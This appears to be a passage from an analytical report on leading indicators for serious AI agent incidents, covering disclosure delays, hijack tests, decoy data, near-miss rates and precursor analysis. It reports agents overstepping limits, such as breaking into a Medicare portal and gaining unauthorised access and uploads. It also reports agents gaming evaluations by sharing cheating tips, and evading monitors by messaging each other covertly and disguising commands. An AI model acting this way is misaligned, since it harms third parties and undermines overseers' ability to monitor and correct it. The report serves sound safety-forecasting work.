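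The breach of an Australian Medicare portal took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on documents tabled in parliament to describe what happened. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. On 19 June the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, but staff there first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The government publicly disclosed the breach on 24 September (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

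OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. If that is right, the breach falls below the threshold, even though it led to a government taskforce. An analyst who counted any access to non-public files would include it.

| Case | Harm began | Became public | Delay | Serious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 24 September | 97 days | No |
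| Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | Yes |
| MONAI Label | 8–10 September | By 20 November | About 10 weeks | Yes |
| Meta Muse | No known harm | 20 November | – | No |

In some cases, nobody outside the company can calculate the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki site and used it to share tips on cheating in evaluations. OpenAI didn't say when it learned of this. In a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said there was no clear standard for reporting such events.

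### Why recent months look safer

Anyone who counted incidents at the end of August 2026 would have found no Medicare breach in June. Such delays make recent months look safer than older ones, because more of their incidents are still unknown. A simple correction is:

corrected number = incidents already public / share usually public by that age

The table applies it to invented counts made on 30 November.

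| Month of incident | Already public | Share usually public by now | Corrected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| August | 4 | 80% | 5 |
| September | 4 | 60% | 6.7 |
| October | 3 | 40% | 7.5 |
| November | 2 | 20% | 10 |

The public count falls from 5 to 2, but the corrected number doubles. The corrected November figure is very uncertain because it is two reports multiplied by five. If incidents arrive independently, the 95% interval for the underlying monthly number is about 1 to 36. For the latest month or two, an analyst should give the interval or omit the figure.

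The shares have to come from incidents old enough that nearly all disclosures have already happened. Only the quickly disclosed recent incidents are visible so far, so including recent incidents would make the usual delay look too short. The correction can't recover incidents that nobody will ever disclose.

A change in disclosure practice can also distort the shares. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six cases at once on 16 September, along with a new framework for tracking and disclosing such behaviour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that four more followed a month later, including two critical ones that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed for months. An analyst who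 counted these cases by publication date would see a surge in the autumn. If the new framework speeds up disclosure, shares based on earlier cases will also overcorrect the counts for the latest months.

### Agents with write access and untrusted input

The first candidate indicator is the number of agents that can both change something and receive text from strangers. An assistant that reads incoming mail and can send replies would count, but one that can only display a summary of the mail would not, because it can't change anything.

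Internet scans and the tool descriptions in the MCP registry can supply part of the count. For private systems, the analyst would need companies' inventories of their agents.

This indicator should give the longest warning, probably several months, because companies usually deploy agents before attackers learn to exploit them. But it measures opportunities for attack, which can grow for years without an incident. If it rises every month, it will be at a record high before every incident, even if it has no predictive value. The analyst should therefore test whether incidents follow months of unusually fast growth.

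The count can also exaggerate the danger if it includes agents that need a person's approval for every change. But excluding them would miss any agent whose owner later turns the approval step off. Manifold rated the flaw in Claude for Chrome as high severity by default, and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking.

### Hijack success under a fixed test

An analyst can run the same set of malicious inputs against the same products every month and record the share that succeed. The 792 prompts that Shi and colleagues wrote for MCP servers could be a starting point. If 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%, so a later rise to 4% would be noticeable.

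If a vendor's change of model made an agent easier to hijack, the test could show it within a day. Attackers might take weeks to notice the same weakness, and the warning would last until they did. This is a guess, because no public series of such tests covers a serious hijack.

The main danger is that developers learn to block the known prompts, so the attack success rate falls while the products remain vulnerable to new ones. To detect this, the analyst should keep the fixed set for comparison and have an independent team write a fresh set each quarter. If the success rate falls on the fixed set but not on the fresh one, developers have probably tuned their products to the test.

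A test made only of malicious text would also miss other kinds of hijack. The forged click in Claude for Chrome did not depend on how well the model resisted injected instructions. In the Muse demonstration, the attack succeeded even though, according to NebuSec, each of the product's controls worked as designed. The test therefore has to cover the whole product and record whether the harmful action happened, not just how the model responded.

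### LLM-in-the-loop flaws unfixed after 90 days

This indicator is the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of flaws in the narrow series that are still open 90 days after being reported. At the fix rate estimated for MCP servers, the share would be about 25%. An increase could mean that developers are falling behind on fixes and hijackers have more known flaws to exploit.

The final figure for flaws reported in January isn't available until April, so the indicator can reveal only problems that last for several quarters. With only 14 flaws a year, a typical quarter has three or four, so one late fix would move the share by 25 percentage points or more.

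The share of flaws that remain unfixed can look too low if vendors disclose flaws only after fixing them, or if the analyst counts partial defences against prompt injection as fixes.

It can also look too low if the analyst counts fixes that users can't install yet. MONAI Label's developers added a fix to the source code on 19 October but still hadn't released a fixed version a month later. This was a conventional flaw, but the same delay can happen with an LLM feature.

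### Probes seen by decoy systems

The data could come from VulnCheck's canaries or from Amazon's decoy network, MadPot. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that MadPot recorded requests from AI agents between 3 October and 5 November 2026. The requests included parts of the agents' working memory from real criminal campaigns.

Decoys can warn of AI-run attacks and of attempts to exploit particular products, but the lead time is short. The decoy system MadPot recorded an attempt to exploit a PHP flaw on 17 October, four days before the flaw became public. Four days could be enough for a vendor to rush out a fix, but not for a company to redesign its agents.

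The raw number of requests is a poor measure because agents can produce so many. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) reports that one failed effort by the attackers behind the MONAI Label case involved more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and another lasted 16 hours and took 148 actions. A count of distinct attackers or campaigns would be more stable, though harder to make. The analyst also needs to keep the set of decoys fixed, because adding decoys raises the count even if attackers do nothing new.

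Decoys can detect attackers who search widely but can miss those who choose specific targets. The MONAI Label attackers supplied a list of university addresses, so a decoy at an address not on that list would probably have recorded nothing. Decoys also won't detect an agent's overreach unless the agent happens to reach a decoy.

### Near misses per million tasks

A near miss is an event in which an agent does something unauthorised but causes no serious harm. The rate is:

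near misses per million tasks = near misses × 1,000,000 / tasks

If monitoring finds 50 near misses in 10 million tasks, the near-miss rate is 5 per million. This rate is the most promising of the five indicators for overreach, and the Hugging Face case suggests how much warning it could give.

| Date | Event inside OpenAI | Days before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents | 60 |
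| 26 May | An agent gains unintended internet access | 46 |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the package server | 15 |
| 4 July | Agent activity makes the server unavailable | 7 |

According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the server and restarted the evaluations. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and probing of its infrastructure became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack.

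This is encouraging evidence for the indicator, but it comes from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitor specifically to find the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack. Nobody has reported how often the same measure rose in training runs that led to no incident, which is needed to estimate the false alarm rate.

Outsiders mostly can't calculate the rate of agent incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and in 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived. The list is useful for studying what happens in these incidents, but it can't be used to calculate a rate because it doesn't include the number of tasks that went well.

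Developers know how many tasks their agents run. OpenAI's monitor, for example, reviews tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents, according to AI News. Developers could publish monthly counts of near misses and total tasks without revealing much about any single run. Chan quotes an analyst who welcomed OpenAI's disclosure framework but noted that it remains internal and voluntary.

A change in monitoring can look like a change in agent behaviour. If a new monitor catches 80% of near misses and the old one caught 40%, the reported rate will double even if the true rate stays the same. The developer can correct for this by running the new monitor on a saved sample of old tasks.

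The number of near misses also depends on the mix of tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A company that removed such tasks from its tests could therefore see far fewer near misses, even if its model was as likely as before to overreach when stuck. Separate rates for different kinds of task would help the company avoid mistaking this drop for safer behavior.

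Agents can also interfere with the evidence. METR found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated in the Hugging Face case, an agent had disguised a command it was running. All the disguises were small in scale. If this became common, a near-miss rate based only on transcripts would be too low, so monitors should also use network and server logs that agents can't edit.

### What nuclear safety can contribute

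Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of accidents that had hardly ever happened. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators took about 20 minutes to recognise the problem. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, the same kind of fault led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed such precursors since 1979. Its analysts take a real event, identify the safeguards that failed, and calculate the probability that the remaining ones would also have failed, leading to reactor core damage. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

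The same idea can turn near misses involving agents into a forecast:

expected serious incidents = sum over near misses of the probability that all remaining safeguards fail

Suppose a company records 200 near misses with three safeguards left and four with one left. If each safeguard independently fails 10% of the time, each of the 200 has a 0.1% chance of becoming serious, and each of the four has a 10% chance. The expected number of serious incidents is 200 × 0.001 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. The next year, the company records 100 near misses with three safeguards left and eight with one left. The total has fallen by almost half, but the expected number of serious incidents has risen to 0.9.

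Developers have little data on how often a monitor misses an agent's action or an approval step fails, whereas nuclear analysts have decades of data on pump and valve failures. Safeguards around agents also tend to fail together. In the Hugging Face case, agents shared each way they found past a restriction, so one agent's success made later successes by others more likely. Multiplying separate failure rates would therefore underestimate the risk.

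Analysts need detailed records to make such estimates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes what an incident report should contain and what developers should keep for investigators, including records of the agent's tool use and its written reasoning. The Decoder reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR also asked that investigators be able to rerun the models involved, interview staff and search training data for similar events. Searching the training data would supply the missing count of near misses that did not lead to a serious incident.

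One shortcut is to assume a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents. In 1931, the American insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. If that ratio held for agents, an analyst could estimate the number of serious incidents by dividing the number of near misses by about 300.

Critics such as the safety consultant Fred Manuele point out that the records behind the ratio aren't available to check. They also argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so an employer can prevent many cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. The same objection applies to agents. In one of OpenAI's six September cases, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking because it needed a citation. Stopping many such uploads might do nothing to prevent a coordinated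 attack on another company. The ratio would also change whenever a company improved its monitoring. Precursor analysis avoids a fixed ratio by judging each event by the safeguards that remained.

### Testing an indicator with numbers

Suppose that 5% of months contain a serious incident, and that an indicator's signal is on before 80% of incidents. It is also on in 20% of the months without one. Over 100 months there would be 5 incidents, 4 of them with a signal beforehand, and 95 quiet months, 19 of them with a false alarm. The signal is on 23 times, so:

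probability of an incident when the signal is on = 4 / (4 + 19) ≈ 17%

When the signal is off, the probability is 1 / 77 ≈ 1.3%. The risk is about 13 times as high when the signal is on, so the indicator is useful. But 19 of the 23 alarms are false, so an alarm would more easily justify a simple precaution, such as checking agents' permissions, than shutting a product down.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. Counting only the attacks on Hugging Face and on MONAI Label users, serious incidents occurred in two of the first 11 months of 2026, or 18%. A base rate of 5% a month is therefore too low for all serious agent incidents worldwide, though it could suit a narrower event, such as a serious hijack of a widely used product. At a base rate of 18%, the same signal would raise the probability to 47%.

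Watching several indicators creates more false alarms. If each of five independent signals is on in 20% of months without a serious incident, at least one will be on in 67% of those months (1 − 0.8⁵). The analyst should decide beforehand which combination counts as a warning.

### Why a few incidents are not enough

If the chance of an incident is 5% a month, collecting five incidents would take more than eight years, and the agents in use would change completely in that time. The estimates would still be imprecise. If the signal came before four of the five incidents, the 95% interval for the true share of incidents preceded by the signal would run from about 38% to 96%. With 5 incidents in 100 months, the base rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. That range alone puts the probability of an incident after a signal between about 8% and 34%.

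Five incidents can still help rule out a useless indicator. A signal that is on in 20% of months for unrelated reasons has only a 0.7% chance of being on before at least four of the five. This holds only if the analyst chose the indicator before looking at the incidents. Someone who tries 50 such signals on the same five incidents has a 29% chance of finding at least one that does this well.

Forecasters can get more data by counting incidents separately at many companies, or by predicting less serious events, which happen more often. But a single new model can cause incidents at many companies in the same month, so their records aren't independent. And an indicator that predicts small incidents may not predict large ones, for the same reason that Heinrich's ratio is unreliable.

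### Registering thresholds in advance

To avoid choosing an indicator after seeing the results, the analyst should publish a dated plan before the test begins. It needs to specify the severity threshold, the data source, the level at which the signal turns on, and the period in which an incident would count as a success. It should also give a probability for each case. An entry for the fixed hijack test might read:

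- Signal: more than 4% of the 1,000 fixed attempts succeed in a month.
- Event: a serious hijack of one of the tested products in the following month.
- Forecast: 17% if the signal is on, 1.3% if it is off.
- Final scoring: six months after the month in question.

The 4% threshold is invented. With past data, the analyst could choose one that would have turned the signal on in no more than 20% of quiet months. The analyst waits six months before scoring each month because incidents may be disclosed late, and until then a correct warning could look like a false alarm.

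One way to score the forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an incident and 0 for none. A lower score is better. If the example's rates are right, a forecaster who always says 5% can expect a score of 0.0475, and one who uses the signal can expect 0.0429. A one-year trial couldn't detect such a small difference, since there is a 54% chance that 12 months pass without an incident.

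The plan should also record what people do when the signal turns on. If OpenAI had stopped its evaluations in late May because of the messages between agents, the attack on Hugging Face might not have happened, and a simple scoring rule would then have counted the warning as a false alarm.
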